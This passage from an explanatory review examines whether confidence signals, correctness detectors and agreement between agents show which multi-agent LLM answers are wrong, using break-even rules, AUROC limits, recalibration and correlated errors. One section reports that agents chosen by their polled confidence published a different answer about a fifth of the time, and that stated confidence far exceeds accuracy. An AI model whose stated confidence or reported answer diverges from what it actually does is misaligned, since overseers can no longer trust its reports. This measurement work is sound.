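The factor is calculated from the published averages, not measured separately. On BIRD it is 1.2, which a detector only slightly better than chance could reach. On 2WikiMultihopQA it is about 100. To do more good than harm, a detector that caught 90% of the wrong messages would have to flag fewer than 1% of the right ones on 2WikiMultihopQA, but could flag up to about 75% of them on BIRD.

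Rarer errors explain only part of this contrast. The lower error rate makes the requirement about ten times stricter, and the lower gain relative to the loss makes it about eight times stricter again. The made-up signal A from the earlier example has a factor of 2.25, which would be enough on BIRD but not on LBMusique, which requires 3.6.

Gong and colleagues also tried a real detector, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave it the upstream message and the receiver's evidence and asked it whether the conclusion was likely to be wrong. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from its precision and detection rate.

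| | BIRD | LBMusique | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60.9% | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.6% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Detection rate divided by false-alarm rate | 7.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Factor needed to break even | 1.2 | 3.6 | about 100 |
| Precision | 91.8% | 81.1% | 35.0% |
| Break-even precision | 66% | 74% | 94% |
| Change in accuracy when the gate hides flagged messages | +6.0 points | +1.4 points | −1.2 points |

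The detector was somewhat worse on 2WikiMultihopQA, but its precision fell mainly because so few messages were wrong. Of the 20 messages it flagged, 13 were correct. The rule predicts the direction of the change on all three benchmarks but is less accurate on the size, giving +3.4 points for BIRD and −2.7 for 2WikiMultihopQA. One likely reason is that flagged messages are not a random sample, so the gain and loss on those questions can differ from the averages. All three changes are small for samples of 120 to 160 questions.

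The fewer errors the upstream agent makes, the more accurate the gate must be to do more good than harm. If g and l stayed at their BIRD values but only 1% of upstream answers were wrong, the detection rate would have to be about 190 times the false-alarm rate.

### When removing wrong messages hurts

The rule depends on the assumption that wrong messages do harm. Gong and colleagues found an exception when Kimi, a stronger model, wrote the upstream messages on LBMusique. Its wrong messages raised the receiver's accuracy by 10.5 points on average. They lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the receiver could solve alone, as usual, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. In most of the cases where a wrong message helped, the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, and the receiver picked it out even though Kimi's conclusion was different. A gate with perfect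 precision, which removes only wrong messages, would have lowered accuracy here.

Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, measured how each proposed solution affected a system's final answer. Five copies of a model each wrote a solution, and another copy, the integrator, read all five and gave the final answer. They then ran the integrator again with one solution removed. On one problem about rolling metal, all five solutions were wrong, but the integrator still found the right answer in 13 of 40 attempts. It failed in all 20 attempts without the solution that contained a usable formula but applied it incorrectly. When a different solution was removed instead, it succeeded in 19 of 20.

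That example shows how far two wrong messages can differ, though Yang and colleagues chose it after seeing the results. For a firmer test, they took 73 wrong-answer messages from Google's Gemma 4 that had seemed helpful and tested each with 20 new runs. The benefit held up for 34, compared with an expected 11 to 21 false confirmations. A rule that used each message's measured effect did 1.6 points better than one that used only whether each answer was right. They found no practical way to predict which wrong messages would help, so a running system cannot yet use the difference.

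The opposite exception is more common in the data of Gong and colleagues. On the four benchmarks other than DROP, showing the messages significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of the 20 combinations of receiver and benchmark. Deleting every message would have helped in those cases without any detector. On BIRD, GLM-5 could solve 87 of the 150 queries alone, while the upstream GPT-4o-mini solved 58, and reading GPT-4o-mini's drafts lowered GLM-5's accuracy by 12.7 points. Even GPT-4o-mini did better without messages on HotpotQA, where it could answer most questions from the evidence. Deleting a wrong message there gained about 20 points and deleting a correct one lost about 5, so the break-even precision was 20%. Half the upstream answers were wrong, so deleting every message would have had a precision of about 50%.

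Gong and colleagues conclude that removing all messages does more harm than good. This holds for GPT-4o-mini on the three benchmarks in the tables above, but not when a strong agent receives messages from a weak one. A designer should therefore compare the system with and without messages before building a gate.

### Other responses to a flagged message

A system can also keep a flagged message and attach a warning. Gong and colleagues compared several kinds of warning. A general note that the message might contain errors gave a small gain, and a warning that identified the wrong answer and the evidence it conflicted with gave the largest. A warning in the same form that cited a made-up conflict gave no gain. The most effective warning requires knowing where the error is, and most correctness signals don't provide that information.

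Another option is to hide the message and pass the question to a different model. With the Gemini detector, this raised accuracy by 9.3 points on BIRD, 7.5 on LBMusique and 2.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The published averages imply break-even precisions of about 37%, 18% and 33%, far below those for hiding the message alone. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the detector's 35% precision was too low to justify hiding the message alone but just high enough to justify switching models as well. Part of the benefit came from using better models, especially on LBMusique, where using the stronger model throughout might work as well. On BIRD, though, GPT-4.1-mini was no better than GPT-4o-mini when each worked alone, yet switching to it on the queries with wrong drafts gained 17.4 points, compared with 10.9 for hiding the message and keeping the same model.

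*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) applied the break-even formula to single steps in mathematical solutions. When an outside monitor flags a step, the system marks that step as having 10% confidence, to make the model reconsider. Across four open models and two prompts, the precision the monitor needed to break even ranged from 20.5% to 81.4%. A prompt that told the model to re-examine doubtful steps lowered the requirement for Qwen2.5-7B from 36% to 28%, but raised it for Mistral-7B from 67% to 81%. The lowest figure, for Phi-4, rests on only 25 problems, but even without it the requirements differ enough that the same monitor could help one model and harm another.

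### Why a good AUROC is not enough

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, this lowered MiniMax-M2.1's accuracy by at least 25 points in every version. Qwen3-8B lost between 2 and 7 points, and no cutoff they tried restored its original accuracy.

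Their rule compares whole runs with and without the intervention. Let p be the share of tasks on which the agent fails by itself, r the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The intervention helps when

p > d / (r + d).

The threshold has the same form as before, but r and d already include the detector's choices about when to act, so p is the agent's failure rate rather than the detector's precision. MiniMax had about 7.3 disruptions for every recovery, which puts the threshold near 88%, but it failed on only 36% of the HotpotQA questions. The three agents gained 4 to 8 points in an idealised calculation where the system intervened only on runs that would have failed, so perfect detection would have removed the harm but brought only a modest benefit.

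The intervention did help in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks where agents usually fail. Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks with Qwen3-8B. The model failed 89% of the time, and the intervention recovered about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes. At those rates, the intervention should help when the failure rate is above 82%, so the rule predicted a benefit. In the full test, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. They recommend such a pilot before any deployment, but at an 11% success rate, 50 tasks contain only five or six successes per run, so the 56% estimate is rough.

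*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) shows that a gate that deletes items from an agent's memory can go from helpful to harmful as its accuracy falls. The experiment began with correct labels for the state of each item and replaced a growing share of them with wrong ones. With perfect labels, deletion raised the scores of three models by 19 to 23 points. At the lowest accuracy tested, it lowered them by about 18 points. Deletion stopped helping when accuracy fell to between 67% and 76%, depending on the model. The paper treats these thresholds as specific to its models and task, and they refer to accuracy across all labels, not precision.

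A system with several gates needs these measurements for each one. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a 2026 study of fixed rules that block an agent's tool calls, four rules together raised task success from 30% to 42%. An audit found that the rule responsible for most of the gain had 100% precision, while another had poor precision and needed revision.

When errors are rare, a small test may be unable to show that a gate works. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a test on 60 mathematics answers, of which only four were wrong. Even a perfect gate could have improved only those four answers, and a statistically significant result required six improvements.

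## Can a model's own confidence show whether its first answer was right?

A model's confidence only partly shows whether its first answer was right. Across six families of open models, the best signal Hu could get from a model about its own first answer had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. That is good enough for a useful gate in some settings, but too weak to keep a group that starts out mostly wrong from agreeing on a wrong answer. The confidence that models state is also far too high. This is easy to correct, but the correction does not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

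### Why blocking harmful revisions requires knowing the first answer

A harmful revision replaces a right answer. So whenever an agent has changed its answer, the questions "was this revision harmful?" and "was the first answer right?" have the same answer. Let c be 1 if the first answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let H be 1 if the revision was harmful and 0 otherwise. On the set F of revised answers,

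H = c, and therefore AUROC(g, H | F) = AUROC(g, c | F)

for any score g. A rule that picks out harmful revisions is a detector of right first answers, whatever its designer had in mind. In the ice-cube example, a gate that blocked Qwen's switch would have needed some sign that heat really does flow from the hand to the ice.

This part of the argument is certain because it follows from the definitions. It assumes only that every answer is either right or wrong, and it holds for any signal, including an outside verifier. It does not determine how good a signal can be. The limit that Hu calls a "wall" comes from a separate claim, based on measurements, that the model's own signals detect right first answers only moderately well.

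Hu's labels count every change away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even if the new answer is also wrong. Changes between two wrong answers are common, and made up a third of the changes that Hao and colleagues attributed to peers' answers. The identity still holds, because these changes are not harmful, but knowing that the first answer was wrong does not show that the new one is worth keeping. The labels also count blocking such a change as a mistake, even though it does not reduce accuracy.

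### What the signals could detect

In Hu's experiments, a model answered a multiple-choice question, saw a tally of peers who disagreed with it, and answered again. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table uses AUROCs to show, for four models, how well a signal detected right first answers across all the questions and how well it separated harmful revisions from other revisions.

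| Model | Right first answers, ARC | Harmful revisions, ARC | Right first answers, TruthfulQA | Harmful revisions, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Harmful revisions were easier to detect than right first answers only for Gemma on ARC, which had 35 revisions, compared with 53 to 143 for the other combinations. The identity does not guarantee this pattern, because the scores for right first answers cover all the questions, while those for harmful revisions cover only questions where the model changed its answer. A signal could in principle work better on the revised answers than on the rest.

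Two more families, OLMo-2 and Phi-3.5-mini, scored between 0.66 and 0.85. Larger models did no better. In a comparison by size, Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored between 0.67 and 0.83. Small differences between scores mean little, since the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored near chance in that comparison but 0.72 in another.

Hu tried several ways to build a better detector:

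- **Confidence.** One gate had a cutoff that let it catch about 95% of harmful revisions, but it also blocked most of the beneficial ones. At no cutoff did it beat a simple rule on the model's confidence.
- **Hidden states.** A probe is a small classifier that reads the activity inside the network. A probe on a single layer reached about 0.61. One that read how the late layers changed under peer pressure reached 0.81 to 0.83.
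- **Written reasons.** A text classifier read Qwen2.5-7B's explanations for 452 revisions and scored 0.46, no better than chance.
- **Repeated sampling.** Asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers varied gave 0.69 to 0.71 for Llama and 0.57 to 0.61 for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen2.5-14B, going from 6 samples to 24 moved the score only from 0.53 to 0.57.
- **Combinations.** A classifier that combined stated confidence with two measures of token probability scored 0.05 lower on average than the best of the three alone. This test used only two small Qwen models and 120 questions at a time.

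Hu also changed the models' internal activity directly, a method called steering. Hu took the difference between a model's average activity on right and wrong answers, then added multiples of it while the model answered again. If this made the model more confident in its right answers, the rate of harmful revisions would fall further than the rate of beneficial ones. For Llama, at moderate steering strengths, neither rate changed by more than 1.3 percentage points, and the two changes differed by less than one point. The small difference therefore mainly shows that moderate steering did very little.

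Stronger steering of Qwen2.5-3B cut the harmful revision rate from 96% to 33% and the beneficial rate from 98% to 68%. Hu does not count this as a usable gate because it also prevents many beneficial revisions. The steering was still somewhat selective, since it removed about 66% of the harmful revisions and 31% of the beneficial ones, whereas blocking revisions at random would remove equal shares of both. The effect did not carry over to Llama, and in Qwen2.5-32B the same steering strength raised the harmful rate by 21 points.

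### How firm the measured limit is

Hu describes each figure in the table as a lower bound, since a better way of reading the same signal could score higher. The detectors tried so far fall well short of perfect, but the experiments don't show how much better another detector might do.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of conditions. All the models have open weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026. Most of the questions were multiple choice. On two tests with free-form mathematical answers, AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.85, with a low end below that of the other tests. The peers gave no reasons, so a detector had no argument to check for a false step or an invented quotation. Such a flaw would also be evidence about the first answer, and the identity would apply to it too, but these experiments don't measure how strong that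 evidence would be.

Other studies have distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately, though for models answering alone. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe on the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored above 0.9 on AIME, a mathematics competition. The probe was trained on other answers to the same kind of problem, and Hu cites earlier evidence that such probes do not transfer well from one skill to another. A designer therefore needs labelled answers from the task at hand to train a probe.

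Combining signals can also help, despite Hu's result. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They ran a model K times on each question, took the most common answer, and scored it by

½ × (share of runs that gave this answer) + ½ × (average confidence of those runs).

| Subject | Stated confidence, one run | Combined score, two runs | Combined score, eight runs |
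|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement between runs worked better with two runs than either signal alone did with eight. Del and colleagues found that the two signals were only weakly correlated when there were few runs, so each added information the other lacked. Hu's combination took all its inputs from a single pass through the model and had to learn their weights from 120 questions, which may explain why it failed. The better method requires a second full run of a model that reasons at length.

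The results also vary by task. With eight runs, one model reached 0.971 on AIME, though on only 60 problems, while the three models averaged 0.681 on law questions. Longer tasks can be harder still. In agent tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

The timing of the confidence measurement also matters. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, showed six small open models a wrong answer repeated six times, without attributing it to anyone. The models gave up 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to check. Across all the harmful revisions in the study, the models gave their right answers an average probability of 0.90 before the switch and the new wrong answers 0.92 afterwards. A gate that reads confidence only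 after the exchange will therefore detect little sign of a problem.

A model's initial confidence barely predicted which answers would change, with a median AUROC of 0.62. Even when a right answer had an initial probability above 0.99, the repeated wrong answer overturned it more than half the time. A gate could still use the initial probability to restore the right answer if the system had recorded that probability before the exchange.

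### What an imperfect signal can achieve

A gate that restores the first answer can be useful even if its AUROC is below 1. Blocking a harmful revision saves one right answer and blocking a beneficial one loses one, so the gate breaks even at 50% precision.

Of the 452 revisions by Qwen2.5-7B whose written reasons Hu examined, 333 were harmful. Blocking all 452 would save 333 right answers and lose at most 119, a net gain of at least 214. If the scores of right and wrong first answers form two bell curves of equal width, a selective gate with an AUROC of 0.86 could block about 78% of the harmful revisions and 22% of the others. Its net gain on these revisions would be about 230 answers, hardly more than from blocking every revision and ignoring the peers altogether.

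The peers in Hu's study always disagreed with the model, which made harmful revisions unusually common. In the live groups that Hao and colleagues studied, peers' answers caused slightly more beneficial changes than harmful ones. Ignoring the peers would not help in such a group, so the quality of the confidence signal matters much more. With 100 harmful and 100 beneficial revisions, the same gate would produce about 56 more correct answers. A gate with an AUROC of 0.57, as measured for Llama on TruthfulQA, would produce about 10 more.

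A weak signal can also be good enough for choosing which cases to debate. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, debate helped on balance when the lead agent's confidence margin was below 0.6, but when the margin was above 0.8, 62% of the changes debate caused were for the worse.

### Why groups need a much better signal

In a group, one agent's harmful revision adds to the peer pressure on the next agent. Hu ran groups of 6 to 24 agents through three rounds of revision. On TruthfulQA, groups that started mostly right ended with the right answer 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run, while groups that started mostly wrong did so 0% to 32% of the time. Neither adding agents nor hiding the peers' confidence changed this.

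A simple model explains where the tipping point lies. Let p be the share of agents that start out right. Of the wrong agents, let μ be the share that give the most popular wrong answer, and let r be the average confidence of wrong agents divided by that of right ones. If agents follow the answer with the most confidence-weighted support, the two sides balance when

p = μr(1 − p), which gives p\* = μr / (1 + μr).

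With measured averages of μ = 0.61 and r = 0.95, p\* is about 37%. The right answer can win without a majority because the wrong agents split their support. The outcomes of the group runs tipped near this value, although Hu did not fit it to them. Because confidence made no difference in those runs, Hu treats the model as an illustration, not an established mechanism.

Hu then added a hypothetical gate to the model and varied its AUROC. The table shows the result for the hardest questions, where wrong agents outnumber right ones by at least four to one. The first two rates follow from the same assumption of two bell curves.

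| AUROC of the gate | Harmful revisions caught | Beneficial revisions blocked | Groups that settle on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no gate) | – | – | 100% |
| 0.64 | 60% | 40% | 98% |
| 0.89 | 81% | 19% | 41% |
| 0.96 | 89% | 11% | 5% or less |

Even the best signal in Hu's multiple-choice tests would leave 41% of these groups stuck on a wrong answer. The 0.96 figure applies to the hardest starting positions in a simplified simulation, so it is not a general requirement for gates. Del and colleagues reported a best score close to that figure, but for only one model working alone on 60 problems.

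### What reduced harmful revisions

Changing the peers' messages worked better than filtering the revisions afterwards. A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed panel (2.35 times on ARC and 1.99 times on TruthfulQA). A designer can avoid creating a false consensus without knowing the right answer, for example by not repeating one agent's answer as if several had reached it independently.

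Hu gives no matching figure for beneficial revisions. In the earlier experiment by Qu and colleagues, a mixed panel corrected fewer wrong answers than one that unanimously gave the right answer. An experimenter can choose a mixed panel, but a live system gets one only if its agents make different mistakes. Using different models does not ensure a better result. In Hu's runs on TruthfulQA, groups of three different models scored 60% to 66%, while their best member scored 71% to 77% alone.

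A second idea is for the model to state in advance what would justify changing its answer. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B, about 37% of 76 harmful revisions broke the condition the model had stated. A model from the same family judged whether the condition was broken, and no person checked its judgments. Broken conditions could be used to flag harmful revisions, but the precision of that flag can't be calculated without knowing what share of beneficial revisions also broke the condition.

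### Stated confidence in a working system

Some multi-agent systems use confidence to decide which agent speaks next. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, audited one at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, worked on 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Each turn had three steps:

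1. Every agent privately submitted an answer and a confidence score. This was the poll.
2. The system picked the agent with the highest score. If several tied, it took the first.
3. That agent wrote a public message, which all the agents could read.

An evaluator that had the reference answer gave the agents hints between rounds, so the system's overall success rate is weak evidence of how it would perform when deployed without an answer key. A deployed system could still collect the confidence scores.

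Across 23,391 polled answers, the agents stated an average confidence of 79%, but only 52% of the answers were right. Higher confidence still tended to go with right answers (AUROC 0.72). The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.10 on the easiest problems to between 0.31 and 0.41 on the harder half.

### Why recalibration does not improve ranking

Jiang and colleagues corrected the scores with isotonic regression. This method replaces each stated confidence score with the share of answers at that level that were right, adjusted so that a higher score never gets a lower replacement. They fitted the correction on half the questions and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

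Expected calibration error fell from 0.278 to 0.008. Part of this drop is automatic, because the method adjusts the same averages that the measure compares. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is harder to improve this way, and it also fell, from 0.302 to 0.208. AUROC hardly changed, from 0.721 to 0.720.

This is because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Let s be the score of a right answer and s′ the score of a wrong one. If a correction f preserves the order of any two different scores, then f(s) > f(s′) exactly when s > s′, so AUROC stays the same. In the earlier invented example, signal A gave 80% to some answers and 40% to others. Changing these numbers to 95% and 10% would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC at 0.71.

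Isotonic regression can also map two different scores to the same value, which turns an ordered pair into a tie. These ties can shift AUROC slightly, and if the original ranking was worse than chance, they can raise AUROC to about 0.5. Isotonic regression cannot show which of two answers with the same score is right. That requires new information, such as the second run that Del and colleagues used.

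Calibration is still useful for choosing a cutoff, because about 70% of answers with a calibrated score of 70% should be right. Before recalibration, a cutoff of 70% kept three quarters of the answers, and 59% of those were right. Afterwards, the same cutoff kept 14% of the answers, and 91% of those were right. Because recalibration preserves the order of the scores, a higher cutoff on the original scores would have selected much the same group, but finding that cutoff would have required the same labelled data as recalibration.

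### Choosing the most confident agent

Despite an AUROC of 0.72, confidence barely helped to choose between agents in the mathematics runs. The most confident agent had the right answer in 49.7% of turns, and an agent picked at random had it in 49.0%. At least one agent was right in 54.9% of turns, so even a perfect choice would have added only about five points over choosing by confidence.

The AUROC of 0.72 is based on comparing answers to different questions. Much of it can come from agents being more confident on easy problems than hard ones, which doesn't help choose between three answers to the same problem. When Jiang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers within the same turn, confidence ranked them correctly only 57% of the time, counting ties as half; a third of the pairs were ties. They also trained a model to predict which answers were right. It reached an AUROC of 0.81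 but chose a right answer in only 49.9% of turns, because its most useful input was the round number, which is the same for every agent in a turn.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass a text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the models' hidden states separated right from wrong answers to the same question, but they added little to a comparison across questions once each question's difficulty was known. A signal should therefore be tested on the decision it will be used for. Knowing that a question is easy can help a system decide whether to keep an agent's first answer, but it can't help the system choose between agents.

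Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter open model from Google, and with a multiple-choice test in biology.

| | gpt-oss, mathematics | gpt-oss, biology | Gemma, biology | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 79.0% | 72.9% | 87.9% | 83.9% |
| Polled answers that were right | 51.8% | 59.3% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Calibration error before and after correction | 0.278, 0.008 | 0.167, 0.023 | 0.438, 0.008 | 0.443, 0.001 |
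| AUROC before and after correction | 0.721, 0.720 | 0.637, 0.630 | 0.537, 0.540 | 0.440, 0.530 |
| Most confident agent right | 49.7% | 53.2% | 39.9% | 36.2% |
| Random agent right | 49.0% | 56.9% | 45.5% | 47.4% |
| At least one agent right | 54.9% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 56.6% |

With Gemma, choosing the most confident agent did 5.6 points worse than choosing one at random in biology and 11.2 points worse in mathematics. Its AUROC of 0.44 in mathematics means wrong answers tended to get higher confidence scores than right ones. The correction reduced calibration error there to 0.001, mostly by giving nearly every answer a confidence close to the average accuracy of 49%, so the corrected scores are little better than the constant signal described earlier.

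In the biology runs with gpt-oss, confidence had an AUROC of 0.637 across questions, yet picking the most confident agent did 3.7 points worse than picking at random. A designer therefore has to test the selection method itself. Random picking had a slight built-in advantage in all four comparisons because it drew only from answers that the system could read. That advantage is unlikely to explain the gap for Gemma, since 98.4% of its polls were readable. Jiang and colleagues give no margins of error for the three additional comparisons.

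### When the public answer differs from the polled one

An agent's confidence score can also belong to a different answer from the one its peers read. In the mathematics runs with gpt-oss, agents were chosen to speak by the confidence scores from their polls, but the chosen agent's public message gave a different answer from its poll in 20.4% of 9,436 cases.

In one example, three agents privately submitted the answers 27, 24 and 30, each with a confidence of 78. The right answer was 27. The system broke the tie in favour of the first agent, whose answer was 27, but that agent's public message concluded with 24. Agents could not see each other's private answers, so it had not copied 24 from the agent that submitted it. In the next round, all three agents settled on 27.

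Most of the changed answers (62%) matched nothing the agent could see when it wrote its message. Of the changes, 17% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 26% turned a right answer into a wrong one, so public answers were 1.7 points less accurate overall than polled ones. A model made by the same developer judged whether two answers matched. When two Gemma models judged instead, the share of changed answers rose to between 26% and 27%.

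In the other three settings, the public answers were more accurate than the polled ones, by 0.9 points for gpt-oss in biology, 3.3 for Gemma in biology and 12.2 for Gemma in mathematics. Requiring agents to publish the answers they gave when polled would have removed those gains at that step. Jiang and colleagues did not test such a rule, and because each public message influences everything the agents write afterwards, these differences cannot show how it would affect the final result.

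## Does disagreement between agents show which answers are wrong?

When two agents disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Agreement is evidence that an answer is right, though weaker than it seems, because language models often make the same mistakes. Both signals are harder to interpret once agents have read each other's answers.

### Two agents and four options

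Suppose two agents answer questions with four options, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If their wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, they give the same wrong answer on a third of that 9%, or 3% of all questions. The agents then agree on 52% of questions, and 49/52 ≈ 94% of the answers they agree on are right.

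Now suppose each agent is still right on 70% of questions, but the agents tend to fail together. Both are wrong on 20% of questions, and they pick the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases.

| Share of questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 60% |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | 20% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3% | 12% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6% | 8% |
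| **Agents agree** | 52% | 72% |
| **Agreed answer is right** | 94% | 83% |

The agents agree more often, but their agreement means less. A system that accepted every agreed answer would accept a wrong one on 12% of questions instead of 3%. If R is the share of questions on which both agents are right, W the share on which both are wrong, and m the chance that two wrong answers match, then an agreed answer is right with probability

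R / (R + mW).

Shared errors can affect both W and m. If the agents failed together on 20% of questions but still spread their wrong answers evenly, agreed answers would be right 90% of the time. The remaining drop to 83% comes from the agents picking the same wrong option more often than an even spread would produce.

Disagreement can also be used to flag the first agent's answers as possibly wrong. With independent errors, it flags 90% of that agent's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. With shared errors, it flags only 60% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. Shared errors raise the flag's precision from 56% to 64% but lower its AUROC from 0.80 to 0.73, so their main harm is that more wrong answers go unflagged. When the agents disagree, the first agent is still right 44% of the time with independent errors and 36% with shared errors, so the system needs another signal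 to choose between the two answers.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. The worked example uses the 60% figure. The other leaderboard, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions. When two models there both answered wrongly, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

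Random picking is a weak baseline for comparison, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error, because two models that gave the same right answer would both be marked wrong. In a running system, though, agreement on a tempting wrong option is as harmful as false agreement from any other cause.

Models that get a question wrong can choose the same wrong answer more often in a specialist field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

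Models also share errors on questions without multiple-choice options. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that models converged on the same wrong answer for 53% of the questions that several of them got wrong in MATH, a set of competition problems. They also showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, though no answer was correct. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35, so part of their agreement comes from similar guessing habits and not from shared knowledge.

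### Whether mixing model families helps

Models from different developers make slightly less similar errors. In the regression by Kim, Garg and colleagues, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2 percentage points more often on HELM and 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared architecture added another 8 points. But even with different developers and architectures, two models of average accuracy gave the same answer on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong on that leaderboard, three times the rate for random picks.

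More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement on wrong answers, a larger difference than that associated with sharing a developer. Choosing the strongest model from each company may therefore give less variety than expected.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three companies, on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of people, but that range comes from earlier work on other questions, so the comparison is rough. A high correlation can also arise without a shared mistake in reasoning. For example, if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who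 say 50% every time have perfectly correlated errors.

These overlaps limit how much voting can improve accuracy. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because a designer needs an answer key to identify the best model.

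Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled 25 answers from each of five open models, for 125 votes per question, and tried five ways of combining them. None consistently beat a single answer across four tests of yes/no or true/false questions. The tests had only 35 to 100 questions each, so they could have missed real gains of several points. On one test, a vote among gpt-oss-20b's own answers scored 79.9%, compared with 74.0% for its average answer, but the margin of error was about 8 points either way.

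One of the five rules, called Surprisingly Popular, is designed to find a minority that knows the truth. Each voter also predicts how the others will vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The 20% who know it is Harrisburg also know that most people will get it wrong, so nearly everyone predicts a large vote for Philadelphia. If the average prediction is 92%, Philadelphia's actual 80% is lower than predicted, and the rule picks Harrisburg. The models rarely included such an informed minority. On 35 expert-level questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, and on the other tests it did no better than chance.

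Agreement between different models can still work well when their wrong answers differ from one another. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across different models to choose among 12 candidate answers from one strong model, Qwen3-235B. On the benchmarks that still left room for improvement, this beat every other selection method tested that didn't use the answer key. On AIME 2024, it got the best score possible from choosing among the candidates, though that competition has only 30 problems.

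The error patterns measured by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues may explain the contrast. On problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, a single wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of the model's wrong responses on MATH, and 20% to 63% on AIME. When wrong answers are scattered, they seldom outvote the right one. A designer can measure this in advance with a few hundred labelled questions from the task, by counting how often the chosen models fail together and how often their wrong answers then match.

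Giving agents different information can also make their judgments differ. In the planning system from *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), agents with separate memories score each candidate plan, and the system favours plans whose scores vary little between agents. Task success rose by an average of 9.75%. The system also records its past misjudgments, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from comparing agents' scores.

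### What a vote means after agents communicate

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, studied how communication changes the meaning of a vote. They combined four open models from different families with five prompting styles to make a pool of 20 agents, and ran groups of them on five tests under five layouts:

- no communication
- a debate with a single exchange of answers
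- a chain, in which each agent read all the answers before its own
- a hub, in which one agent read everyone else's answers
- a tree, in which each agent above the bottom level read the answers of two others

The most common answer won, and its share of the votes served as a simple measure of confidence.

Huang, Li and colleagues name two ways this measure can be wrong. In diversity-induced under-confidence, the wrong agents scatter over many answers, so the vote share understates how often the winning answer is right. This happened on grade-school mathematics when the agents did not communicate. In communication-induced over-confidence, agents influence each other towards the same wrong answer, which makes the vote share too high. This happened on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when the agents communicated in a chain.

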